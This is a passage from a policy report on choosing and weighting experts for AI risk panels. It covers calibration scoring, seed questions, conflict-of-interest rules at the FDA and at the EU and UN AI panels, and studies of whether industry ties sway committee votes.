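Six of the ten answers fell outside Carla's ranges, when only one should have. Her mismatch is 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.44 + 0.2 ln 0.44 + 0.3 ln 6), or about 15. A well-calibrated expert would have a mismatch that large only about 0.2% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.05 she gets no weight, and without a cut-off she would get less than 1% of the weight. Ben has a lower calibration score than Ana, but his narrower ranges make up for it, so the two get equal weight.

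The panel asks for the chance that a harm will exceed a dangerous level. Ana says 10%, Ben 20% and Carla 90%. The plain average is 40%, while the weighted average is 15%.

Ten questions are too few to distinguish Ana's calibration from Ben's. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with the same calibration scores as Ana and Ben who gave identical low and high values on every question. The lower-scoring expert's middle values were exactly right on four questions, which put those answers in the second bin. Hanea and Nane advise treating both experts as well calibrated. A score as low as Carla's is much clearer evidence of poor calibration.

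Analysts usually try several cut-offs and keep the one that makes the combined answer score best on the seed questions. This can give zero weight to good experts whose knowledge the others already supply. Hanea and Nane admit that this makes analysts nervous, and a government would find it awkward to explain a zero weight to an eminent panel member.

### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

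A fair test of performance weights needs questions that were not used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score (calibration × information) than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison and found that performance weights scored better in 42 of 49 studies.

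The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. In the larger comparison, the average calibration score on the held-back questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. Giving up some calibration for narrower ranges is a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but it may be a bad one for a government worried about catastrophe, because a narrow range can miss the extreme outcomes that matter most to it.

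Cooke is an author of both comparisons, and earlier checks by other researchers were less favourable to performance weights. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but not when they expanded the set to 40. These researchers removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Colson and Cooke object that this method favours equal weights, because removing a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly.

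Colson and Cooke use a coin that lands heads and tails equally often to illustrate the bias caused by leaving one result out of the record. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, so on the full record both earn equal weight. If one tail is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a 32% chance instead of 50%. The objection is sound, but Colson and Cooke's own method also has a weakness, because with ten seed questions each test uses only two.

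Experts do seem to differ in how well they perform. When Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel, the shuffled panels could not reproduce the large gaps in performance between the actual experts. But a panel can get most of the benefit of performance weighting without seed questions, by asking experts for ranges and combining the full ranges with equal weights. When Cooke and colleagues compared single best estimates, averaging the experts' middle values typically produced an error 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the full ranges with equal weights did.

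In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) points out that the calibration score is calculated as if seed questions were independent, although many share a cause, such as the same economic shock in several countries. One surprise can make a good expert miss several answers at once. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

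### Seed questions for AI risk

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that are about the panel's own subject and whose answers become known soon after the experts reply. There are many such questions about AI, such as how a forthcoming model will score on a safety test, how many serious incidents a regulator will record next quarter, or how long a new safeguard will withstand attack. Questions about unpublished test results would also work, provided no candidate had seen the results.

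These questions would test judgement about AI capabilities and near-term incidents. Their outcomes would probably share a cause, since an unexpectedly fast year of progress would make many answers wrong at once. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, the whole set can't be worth more than about 15 independent questions, however many it contains.

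It is less clear that good answers to seed questions would identify the people to trust on catastrophe. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies suggesting that experts who were better at estimating single quantities were worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Estimating the chance of disaster in the five-safeguards example required that second skill. Seed questions also cannot be used to check experts' predictions about whether some future AI will adopt goals of its own.

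*Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists performance weighting as a standard method in high-stakes fields, but AI risk studies from 2025 or 2026 that used it are hard to find. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives experts simple calibration exercises to prepare them to make estimates. Saeri and colleagues say their Delphi averages summarize "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved challenge.

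Forecasting tournaments offer a larger pool of people with tested accuracy, but that accuracy has not been tested on long-run risks. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median specialist in the subject gave a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, a figure cited by Saeri and colleagues. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The superforecasters' record, which might lead an official to side with them, comes from questions that resolved within months or a few years.

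Short-run results can favour one side only if the sides predicted different results. The Forecasting Research Institute's three groups nearly agreed on the length of task AI could complete by the end of 2026, so they will score about equally on that question, and the result won't help settle their disagreement about later years. The benchmark forecasts that Epoch AI examined are more useful for judging views on timing, because people with different timelines predicted different gains. But being right about the speed of progress doesn't mean someone is right about the danger.

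### The dispute over the EU panel

The choice of members for the EU's Scientific Panel put these tests into practice. Before the appointments, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the panel needed people who had uncovered the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models while working outside the leading companies. He thought earlier European expert groups had relied on generalists who were close to policy debates but far from the technology. He also wanted members in their 20s and 30s who would do the work, and he objected to national quotas. Selecting members by citations and seniority would have excluded many of the people he had in mind.

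The objection to relying only on independent evaluators of advanced models is that it would narrow the field to one research community. There are few of them, and they probably read the same papers and share many assumptions. If they resemble the safety researchers in Field's survey, they are also much more worried than other academics, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than their number suggests. The European Commission's regulation calls for a broader panel, with scientific, technical or sociotechnical expertise, including knowledge of the sectors that use AI, of fundamental rights and of equality where appropriate.

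Zenner's argument is strongest for the panel's technical duties, such as advising on how to test a model, because someone who has never tested one may not notice that a test is easy to game. It is weaker for judging how a model's failures would affect a hospital or people's rights. The Commission assigns small teams to individual tasks, so it needs enough evaluators to staff the technical ones and can fill other seats with other experts. It could check whether hands-on experience improves judgement by asking evaluators and generalists to predict the results of forthcoming model tests and comparing their scores.

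## What counts as a conflict of interest

Zenner wanted the EU panel to include people outside the leading companies who had tested advanced models. An outsider needs a company's cooperation to test its unreleased model, and may have to sign an agreement with the company or take a fee. The experience that qualifies such a candidate can therefore also give them a conflict of interest. Whether it does depends on how the appointing body defines the term, and the main bodies define it differently.

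### Conflict, bias, appearance and prior position

A conflict of interest depends on what an expert stands to gain or lose, so an official can check for one before the panel meets by comparing the expert's interests with the panel's question. The same expert may have a conflict on some questions but not others. An employee of a company that sells chatbots has a conflict when the panel judges whether chatbots harm teenagers, but probably has none when the panel judges how well AI forecasts floods.

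Taken literally, the definition covers almost anyone with a pension. Suppose a panel's finding cuts one AI company's share price by 5%. A former employee with $400,000 in its shares loses $20,000. A professor with $400,000 in an index fund, 1% of it in that company, loses $200. Both have a conflict under the definition, but few people would exclude the professor. A workable rule needs a threshold, or an official who can decide that an interest is too small to matter.

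Bias is harder to establish than a conflict of interest, because somebody has to examine the expert's judgements. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, from a network of science academies called the InterAcademy Partnership, names the two separately and warns that allegations of either can undermine a report from a fully competent panel. At the FDA, they have different consequences. A member with a conflict normally misses one meeting, while officials can remove a member from the committee for "a demonstrated bias that interferes with the ability to render objective advice", according to GAO. A strong opinion alone would not meet that standard.

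An appearance of partiality depends on what a reasonable outsider would think. A member whose close friend runs the company under review may gain nothing from the decision and may judge it fairly, yet a reasonable outsider who knew of the friendship would doubt the member's impartiality. Officials can establish that a member appears partial without examining the member's judgement, but they have to guess what the outsider would think.

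A prior public position is a view that an expert published or argued for before joining the panel. Some of the experts due to sit on the FDA's peptides committee in July 2026 had promoted peptides, so they had a prior public position. Any of them who earned money from peptides also had a conflict of interest.

### Whether strong views are a conflict

Some people would call a strong published view a conflict in itself, an "intellectual conflict of interest". A researcher who has warned for ten years that AI agents will deceive their makers stands to gain reputation, and perhaps grants, if a panel agrees, and to lose reputation if it doesn't. A researcher who has spent ten years calling such warnings science fiction has the opposite stake. Scientists may care more about this kind of stake than about a few thousand dollars in shares. It is also harder to remove, because a member can sell shares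 before the first meeting but has no similar way to give up a stake in their own reputation.

Prominent researchers may also steer a panel towards the topics they already study. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, observe that the report covers catastrophic risk much more fully than the harms of existing AI systems, and that this matches the research agendas of some of the panel's best-known members. Without doubting those members' integrity, they object that the panel did not explain how it chose its topics. Readers therefore can't tell whether it weighed the risks against each other or wrote about what its members knew best.

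The case against counting strong views as a conflict of interest is that they often come from expertise. Someone who has studied deception in AI for ten years ought to have an opinion, and a rule against opinions would leave the panel with people who had never looked into the matter or had kept quiet. Readers can also look up a published view and allow for it, which they can't do with a shareholding until someone declares it. If strong views counted as conflicts, a company that wanted a critic off a panel could cite the critic's own papers as evidence. And if every member had a conflict, a member who owned a million dollars of the company's stock would look no more conflicted than the rest.

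The appointing body can resolve much of this disagreement by asking how specific the stake is. When a panel judges whether a particular experiment was sound, the scientist who ran it has a personal stake in the answer and should leave the room, as a shareholder would. Someone who wrote a general book on the dangers of AI has no such stake in most of the panel's questions. The appointing body can record the book as a prior public position and consider it when choosing the other members. Treating the book as a conflict would imply recusal from the panel's entire subject, which isn't possible for a member.

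### How the FDA decides

Most standing members of FDA committees are special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130 days a year, so a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, applies to them. According to GAO, it generally bars them from taking part in meetings that could affect their own financial interests or those of people such as a spouse or child.

Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form. They list current investments, retirement plans, contracts and grants linked to the topic, including those of a spouse, dependent child or business partner. They also list relevant jobs and consulting work, even if still under negotiation, and any relationship that might look like a conflict. For speaking, writing and work as an expert witness, they need only go back 12 months. FDA officials told GAO that they consider other sources unreliable or not directly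 relevant and do not check the answers against them, so the agency may never learn of a shareholding that a member forgets or hides.

A member with a financial conflict misses the meeting unless officials grant a waiver. The statute allows two kinds:

- Under section 208(b)(1), officials must find that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the member's service.
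- Under section 208(b)(3), which applies only to advisory committee members, they must find that the need for the member's service outweighs the potential for a conflict.

A small enough holding passes the first test even if many other people could do the member's job, while the second test allows a large holding when the member is hard to replace.

For a January 2025 meeting on an injection for leg pain, officials gave a waiver to a member who owned shares in two competing firms. The shares were worth between $25,000 and $50,000, less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. Officials found that such a small holding was unlikely to affect the member's service, and said the committee needed the member's expertise. The case also shows that a conflict can bias an expert against a product as well as for it, since a shareholder in a rival firm might profit if a new product fails.

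A separate regulation, 5 C.F.R. 2635.502, covers the appearance of bias. When a reasonable person might question a member's impartiality, officials can still grant an "appearance authorization", but only if they decide that the government's interest in having the member on the panel outweighs the concern that people may question the integrity of the agency's work.

The public learns much more about waivers than about authorizations. At least 15 days before a meeting, the FDA must publish the type and size of any interest it has waived, and its reasons. It does not publish appearance authorizations; officials say government ethics rules generally forbid it. The members' forms are confidential too. Across the 17 opioid meetings that GAO examined, the FDA recorded 15 recusals. It also allowed someone to take part despite a known problem eight times, through one published waiver and seven unpublished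 appearance authorizations.

Recusals and waivers are more common in some fields. Between June 2018 and the end of fiscal year 2024, the FDA's cancer drugs committee recorded 57 recusals and 24 waivers from 673 invitations, or about 8% and 4%. The opioid committees' rates were 3% and 0.2%. Cancer specialists may have more ties to drug companies, which would make it harder to find replacements who have none. AI is probably closer to cancer research in this respect. These figures leave out experts whom the FDA never invited because it already knew about their ties.

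The tests in the statute are vague, and the FDA has not told the public how it applies them. For example, an interest must not be "so substantial" as to affect a member's service, but the public can't find out how large an interest the agency considers substantial. Earlier FDA guidance set out ten steps for deciding whether a member had a conflict and whether the need for that member outweighed it. The agency withdrew that guidance in 2019, intending to update it. A 2012 law also required the FDA to issue guidance on how it reviews interests that members disclose but that don't disqualify them. In March 2026, GAO found that the agency had not issued this guidance and had set no date for doing so. The FDA's parent department agreed with GAO's recommendations to set a date and to publish the current method in the meantime.

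The strict rules also cover only committee members. The FDA can let a guest speaker with a conflict address a committee without a formal waiver if the speaker acknowledges the interest at the meeting. Of the 22 guest speakers at the opioid meetings, 15 made a statement about their financial interests. Members of the public who speak don't have to disclose anything, although most at these meetings did. Several said the company whose drug was under review had paid for their travel or lodging. A panel on AI that invites companies to present evidence would have the same gap unless its rules covered speakers.

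### How other bodies' rules compare

The EU panel has a stricter rule on jobs and contracts than the FDA does. Under the European Commission's regulation, a member may not be an employee of an AI provider, or have a contract with one, "which could affect their independence" at any time during the two-year term. Without the qualifying phrase, the rule would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot, since they have a contract with its provider. The phrase also lets the Commission decide that a particular contract is harmless. Members must declare anything that people might reasonably think compromises them, including the circumstances of close family, and the panel's secretariat must publish the declarations. The Commission also considers possible conflicts each time it assigns a member to a task.

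The regulation does not mention shares. An earlier draft said that experts "shall not have financial or other interests in a provider", according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*. ICCL welcomed that line, but the final text lacks it. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, ICCL argued that the Commission should avoid even the appearance of a conflict, because AI companies would otherwise challenge its decisions in court and win. It also thought the Commission could not "actively manage" conflicts in a field where companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics. ICCL's argument does not address a drawback of a strict rule on appearances, which is that companies could use it against their critics on the panel as easily as others could use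 it against experts friendly to the companies.

The UN panel's rules are looser. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, when nominated and on a continuing basis if appointed. It does not require the UN to publish the disclosures or members to recuse themselves. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it was more explicit about perceived conflicts, asking for "actual, potential and perceived" ones.

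The resolution also doesn't bar company employees, though it allows no more than two members with the same affiliation. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory among the 40 members. The EU's rule would probably exclude both. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as a member of the UN's earlier advisory body on AI. But that body gave policy advice, while the new panel is supposed to provide independent science.

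Tucker and colleagues compare the UN panel with three older bodies. The IPCC collects confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a searchable database of members' declaration forms.

| Body | Main rule | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
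| FDA | A financial conflict means recusal, unless officials grant a waiver | Waivers and the reasons for them |
| EU AI panel | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence | Each member's declaration |
| UN AI panel | Members must disclose conflicts to the UN | No individual declarations as of July 2026 |
| IPCC | A standing committee reviews declarations | No individual declarations |
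| WHO | Members declare their interests | Interests, ahead of meetings and reports |
| EMA | Members file disclosure forms | A searchable database of the forms |

Publishing declarations of interest and excluding people are separate choices. The FDA excludes members with financial conflicts but keeps their disclosure forms secret. The EU panel publishes every declaration but does not explicitly bar shareholders. Readers can judge for themselves whether an EU panel member's shares matter, but at the FDA they have to trust the officials who read the forms.

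### Six AI candidates

Suppose six people apply to join a panel that will judge whether AI agents could escape human control.

The first candidate left an AI company last year and still holds shares in it. This is a clear conflict, because a warning from the panel could lower the value of the shares. Under the FDA's rules, the candidate would have to stay off the panel or get a waiver, which might be hard to justify if the shares make up most of their savings. The EU's ban on jobs and contracts does not clearly apply to a former employee, but the candidate would have to declare the shares, and the Commission could still decide that the candidate was not independent. The UN resolution would require the candidate to disclose the shares but attaches no consequence. Selling the shares would end the financial conflict, but loyalty to old colleagues, or a grudge against them, might still bias the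 candidate.

The second is an academic whose laboratory runs on computing power donated by an AI company. The academic receives no money, but could lose the donation by annoying the company, and may be unable to do the research without it. The EU could treat the donation agreement as a disqualifying contract if the academic signed it, but if the university signed it, the academic might have no contract with the company. The EU rule could also miss a donor that makes chips but does not provide AI systems. A broad duty to declare interests works better here than a list of banned relationships, and all three bodies have such a duty.

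Laboratories pay the third candidate to evaluate their models. The EU's rule excludes someone who has such a contract in their own name, but it may not exclude an employee of an evaluation firm, because the firm holds the contract. The FDA's form covers contracts and consulting work, so FDA staff would at least see the tie. It is hard to say which way this conflict would bias the candidate. An evaluator may want to please clients by finding their models safe, but would also get more work if governments became alarmed and demanded more testing.

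The fourth is a university researcher funded by a philanthropist who invested in an AI laboratory. The researcher owns no shares and would lose out only if the philanthropist cut off the funding over the panel's conclusions. The FDA's appearance rule fits this case best. GAO's examples of an appearance issue include a close relationship with someone whose financial interests the committee could affect. The EU's duty to declare perceived conflicts would probably cover it too. Under the UN's final wording, the researcher could more easily conclude that there was nothing to disclose, since the money didn't come from the laboratory.

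The fifth runs a safety organisation that competes with the laboratories for researchers and influence. A rule aimed only at ties to AI companies would miss this person, but donors may give more to the organisation if the panel finds the danger serious. If the organisation is also building an AI system that it presents as a safer alternative, its head is in much the same position as the FDA member with shares in competing firms, and the EU would have to ask whether the organisation was itself an AI provider. If it is not building one, the head's main interest is in donations, which the FDA's financial rule might not cover because their link to the panel's conclusion is so uncertain. The head's published warnings about AI are a prior public position and would not be a conflict on their own.

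The sixth is a scientist with several advisory and funded roles at once. Yoshua Bengio is a real example. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, traces how two of his British roles overlap with public funding:

- The British government chose Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report. In April 2025 it gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. Mila was to employ researchers and writers who answered to him as chair.
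- In July 2025 he joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British research-funding programme. LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won a grant of up to £697,756 from the programme for a project he leads.

The money goes to the organisations. Kahl stresses that he is raising questions for the institutions and making no allegation against Bengio. The government told the House of Lords that the Alignment Project's board has no role in choosing which projects to fund. According to Kahl, its answer did not cover what interests board members had declared or whether any had recused themselves. The government prepared a conflict assessment for the Mila contract, as the law requires, but would not commit to publishing even a summary.

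Someone in Bengio's position could gain from a panel's conclusion, because governments that fear losing control of AI may spend more on the kind of research LawZero does. This link is weak, and almost any AI researcher has a similar stake in their own field. It would be much stronger if a panel had to judge a programme that paid for its chair's work. The EU's ban on contracts with AI providers doesn't cover money from a government. A declaration would list each role, but Kahl is concerned that every institution checks only its own decision, so nobody has to examine how the roles affect each other. One appointment can also serve as a credential for the next. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page introduces Bengio as a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. A later appointing body might wrongly assume that an earlier one had already checked a candidate's interests.

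### The dispute over the UN panel

The first public complaint about a UN panel member's interests concerned a state. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. An expert whose job or safety depends on a government could lose it over a report the government dislikes. Rules that cover only ties to AI companies would miss this conflict, but the UN's wording covers it by including professional and personal interests.

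The UN panel's own leaders largely determine how it handles such cases. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write its conflict-of-interest rules without guidance from governments or the founding resolution, whereas at the IPCC a plenary of all member states decides the rules. This protects the panel from governments, but members end up writing the rules for judging their own interests.

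In July, Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel's preliminary report for not declaring members' interests. The report named its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money came from the technology industry. It did not say how much each had given or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They asked it to publish full declarations and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules for recusal. They also complained that the report smoothed over disagreement among members.

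They disclosed ties of their own. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. The disclosures took a few sentences and let readers decide how much the ties matter.

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Under its rules, the UN expects some members to have conflicts and requires them to disclose them, so this acknowledgement is not an admission of wrongdoing. It is also unclear which way ties to these donors would push the panel. Four days earlier, the panel had published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in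 that was unflattering to OpenAI. An investor in one of OpenAI's competitors might have welcomed that, but the brief also questioned how the industry in general trains AI agents.

The UN appears to have done more than its resolution requires. According to Kahl, it assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them, and agreed on recusal or other measures where necessary. That would answer part of Tucker and colleagues' criticism, but outsiders can't see which members agreed to stand aside from which subjects. The UN would have to publish the recusals as well as the declarations for outsiders to check whether anyone with a conflict worked on the OpenAI brief.

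## Should experts with industry ties be excluded

An appointing body that excludes everyone with an industry tie has no recusals to decide on or publish. ICCL asked the European Commission for a rule of this kind while the Commission was preparing the EU's Scientific Panel. In September 2024 ICCL quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." Two months later ICCL proposed that any conflict of interest in a candidate's declaration should make the candidate ineligible, which would have left the Commission with no conflicts to consider when it assigned tasks. The Commission did not adopt so strict a rule.

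People who oppose exclusion reply that experts acquire industry ties because of their knowledge. The economist John Calfee, who sometimes consulted for industry himself, made this argument about the FDA's committees in the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. He said manufacturers need consultants and "tend to go after the best researchers".

The case for exclusion depends on four claims:

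- Industry ties sway experts' judgement.
- Disclosing a tie does not cure its effect.
- There are enough qualified experts without ties.
- A panel gains more in impartiality than it loses in knowledge.

A government might also exclude people with ties to win public trust, even if the ties had no effect on anyone's judgement.

### Whether ties sway votes

Most of the evidence comes from the FDA's committees. For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Lurie, Almeida and colleagues read the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant had disclosed a financial conflict. When the researchers removed the votes of everyone with a conflict, no majority changed sides.

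The Los Angeles Times reported this as true of all 221 meetings, but Lurie and colleagues could analyse yes-or-no votes on products at only 76 of them. By their figures, someone with a conflict voted at 43 of those 76. Even if ties reversed 7% of such votes, a sample of 43 would contain no reversals about one time in twenty.

Removing these votes made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 of the 43 meetings. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because Lurie and colleagues measured the margin in votes. If a committee backs a drug by 12 votes to 0, removing any three members reduces the margin to 9.

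The comparison of individual votes is more informative. At meetings where members disagreed, members with any conflict of interest were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as those without one. Oddly, members with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to support it. Ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings were available for that comparison, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may reflect a generally favourable attitude to industry. If so, a member who sold the shares or ended the contract could still vote the same way.

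Industry ties may have decided the result of a 2005 meeting, not included in the study, on the painkillers Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra. Lurie (2007) reports in *Presentation to the IOM Committee on Conflict of Interest in Medical Research* that members who had consulted for industry cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the consultants, the committee would have recommended against returning Vioxx to the market and against keeping Bextra on it. The FDA never let Vioxx return, and Bextra later came off the market despite the vote.

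*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the sponsor, the company whose product was under review, had odds of voting for the sponsor 1.49 times those of members with no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor and no competitor, the odds were 4.97 times those of members with no ties. If a member with no ties has a 50% chance of voting for a product, these ratios correspond to chances of 60% and 83%.

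Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds of supporting the sponsor compared with members with no ties, a difference that chance could explain. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* also reports that members who took honoraria from both sides had lower odds of supporting the sponsor than members with no ties. Someone who works for several rival companies may have less reason to please any one of them. But the p-value for the 1.16 figure implies a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 1.8, which includes the 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor, so several ties may not be safer than one. The advisory-board figure is also imprecise, with a range of roughly 1.6 to 15.

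The economists Golec and Cooper (2015) reached a different result in *FDA Advisory Committees*. They examined more than 5,700 votes at 316 meetings and found almost no evidence that ties affected voting. Members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than others to disagree with the FDA when it went on to approve a drug. Golec and Cooper take agreement with the FDA as a sign of good judgement, but a member who voted yes to everything would also never disagree with an approval. The institute that published their report had a Pfizer lawyer on its board. On the other side, Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a prominent critic of the FDA.

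*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019), the later, published version of this research, used two definitions of a tie. Members with ties were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but significantly less likely to under a broader one. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than ties did.

Camara and Kyle, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, used a statistical model of voting to estimate each panel member's skill and bias separately. They identified financial ties from members' scientific publications and government records. Members with ties were more likely to vote for a drug, and they were also more skilled. Removing the ties would have only a small effect on the chance of a vote in favour.

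The studies differ partly because the researchers counted different things as ties. A member tied only to the sponsor gains if the drug succeeds, while a member tied only to a rival may lose. Researchers who group these members together can miss opposite effects. Some also studied whole committees, where a few biased votes don't change the outcome if the majority is large, while others studied individuals. The rules also changed during the period. A 2007 law barred members whose finances a meeting could affect and, as the FDA explained, capped the number of waivers.

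All these estimates are hard to apply to a panel without screening, because the FDA had already removed some people with the largest conflicts before the votes. The effect could be larger among the people it removed. The researchers also could not observe the same member with and without a tie. A doctor who already thinks well of a drug may be more likely both to advise its maker and to vote for it.

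The evidence therefore supports excluding people with a close tie to the company under review, such as a seat on its advisory board, but gives much less support to excluding anyone who has ever worked with industry. A panel on AI risk would need to adapt this rule, because it often judges a danger that concerns all AI companies. A consultant to five AI labs may favor none of them over the others and still have a reason to protect them all.

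### Whether disclosure is enough

Lurie argues that disclosure shifts responsibility onto the reader, who has to work out what a $50,000 shareholding means for an expert's advice. In a randomised trial that Lurie cites, members of the British Medical Association received the same paper with or without a declaration of its authors' interests. Those who saw the declaration rated the paper less valid and less believable, but the trial does not show whether they lowered their ratings by the right amount.

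Readers can adjust for industry ties less easily in a panel's report than in a paper. If one of 40 members has a tie, readers can't tell which sentences that member changed or whom the member persuaded. Lurie told the Los Angeles Times that a member with a conflict may influence a neighbour who has none. Publishing more detail about ties doesn't seem to keep people who have them off panels. The FDA began asking for fuller disclosure in January 2002, and Lurie and colleagues found little change afterwards in how many members had conflicts or recused themselves.

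Declarations also miss indirect ties, where a company funds an organisation in which a panel member is active. FDA committees usually include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who seldom have direct ties to drug companies. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined the advocacy groups in which these representatives were active, covering 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group funded by a drug company, and at 11% the sponsor itself funded the group. The representatives often did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting.

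Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common the ties were and did not study votes, so their figures can't show that the money influenced anyone. The FDA may also have knowingly allowed some of the ties. Xu and colleagues, whom Kanter and Mankowitz cite, found that the agency issued unpublished appearance authorizations at 27% of meetings. An AI panel that recruits members from civil society could have the same problem if a technology company, or a philanthropist with shares in one, funds their organisations.

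Disclosure therefore does not solve the problem of industry ties, but officials have options short of excluding the expert from the panel. An official who knows about a tie can keep the member out of one discussion, refuse them a vote, or give the drafting to somebody else.

### Whether there are enough experts without ties

Lurie points out that each time the FDA considered stricter conflict-of-interest rules, critics said it could not fill its committees without people who had conflicts, and that the agency tightened the rules anyway. He quotes an editorial in *The Lancet* that found the claim hard to believe in a country with 125 medical schools. In the 2006 study, seven of the 16 committees had conflict rates of 20% or less.

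A consultancy working for the FDA tried to find replacements for advisory committee members who had needed conflict-of-interest waivers. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) took 17 of these members and looked for people with at least the average expertise of members with waivers. They found 70 candidates, but many looked likely to need waivers too, judging by the interests declared in their papers. The researchers called the prospect of a conflict-free committee "speculative". They did not contact any of the 70, so they could not say how many were willing to serve.

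The FDA's recruitment methods may have contributed to the shortage. FDA staff and former members told GAO in 2008 that the agency and industry wanted the same leading experts. Officials considered word of mouth their most effective recruitment method, although it produced a limited number of names. GAO concluded that wider outreach might have helped.

In a letter, ICCL said the Commission would have no difficulty finding excellent and impartial AI experts, because the EU and its member states fund so many academics. But ICCL also quoted a senior US antitrust official who had found it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". If that is also true of AI, the strict rule ICCL wanted would leave few candidates. ICCL's fallback was to send experts with conflicts to the Advisory Forum.

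The Commission found 60 people under its narrower rule on jobs and contracts, so a large panel can do without company employees. It might not have found 60 who also had no company grants, shares or donated computing power. A panel on how AI affects schools or courts could probably meet that stricter standard, but it would be much harder for a panel on the newest models, because the companies control access to those models.

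The number of experts left also depends on whose money the rule covers. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, arguing that people who depended on its money might not advise it independently. The directive mainly affected university researchers, many of whom studied pollution, and did not bar people funded by the industries that the EPA regulates. A federal court struck it down in 2020 because the agency had not properly explained the change. Public research grants can create a conflict of interest, for instance when a committee reviews the programme that pays its members. But a rule that excludes experts for taking public money and not for taking company money can make a panel more dependent on industry.

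### What a panel loses by excluding insiders

Committee members with waivers for financial interests seem to be more accomplished. Ackerley and colleagues scored 124 FDA committee members on their publications, citations and years of experience. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 and the others 0.31. The size of the financial interest, typically about $14,500, was unrelated to the score. But the scores measure general prominence, and a prominent scientist may know little about the drug under review.

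Cooper and Golec found that members' average expertise fell sharply after the 2007 law in effect excluded people with conflicts of interest. Votes for approval went up. If industry ties had been the main reason for favourable votes, approvals should have fallen. Less expert members may be worse at spotting problems in a company's data, though changes in the drugs the committees reviewed could also explain some of the rise.

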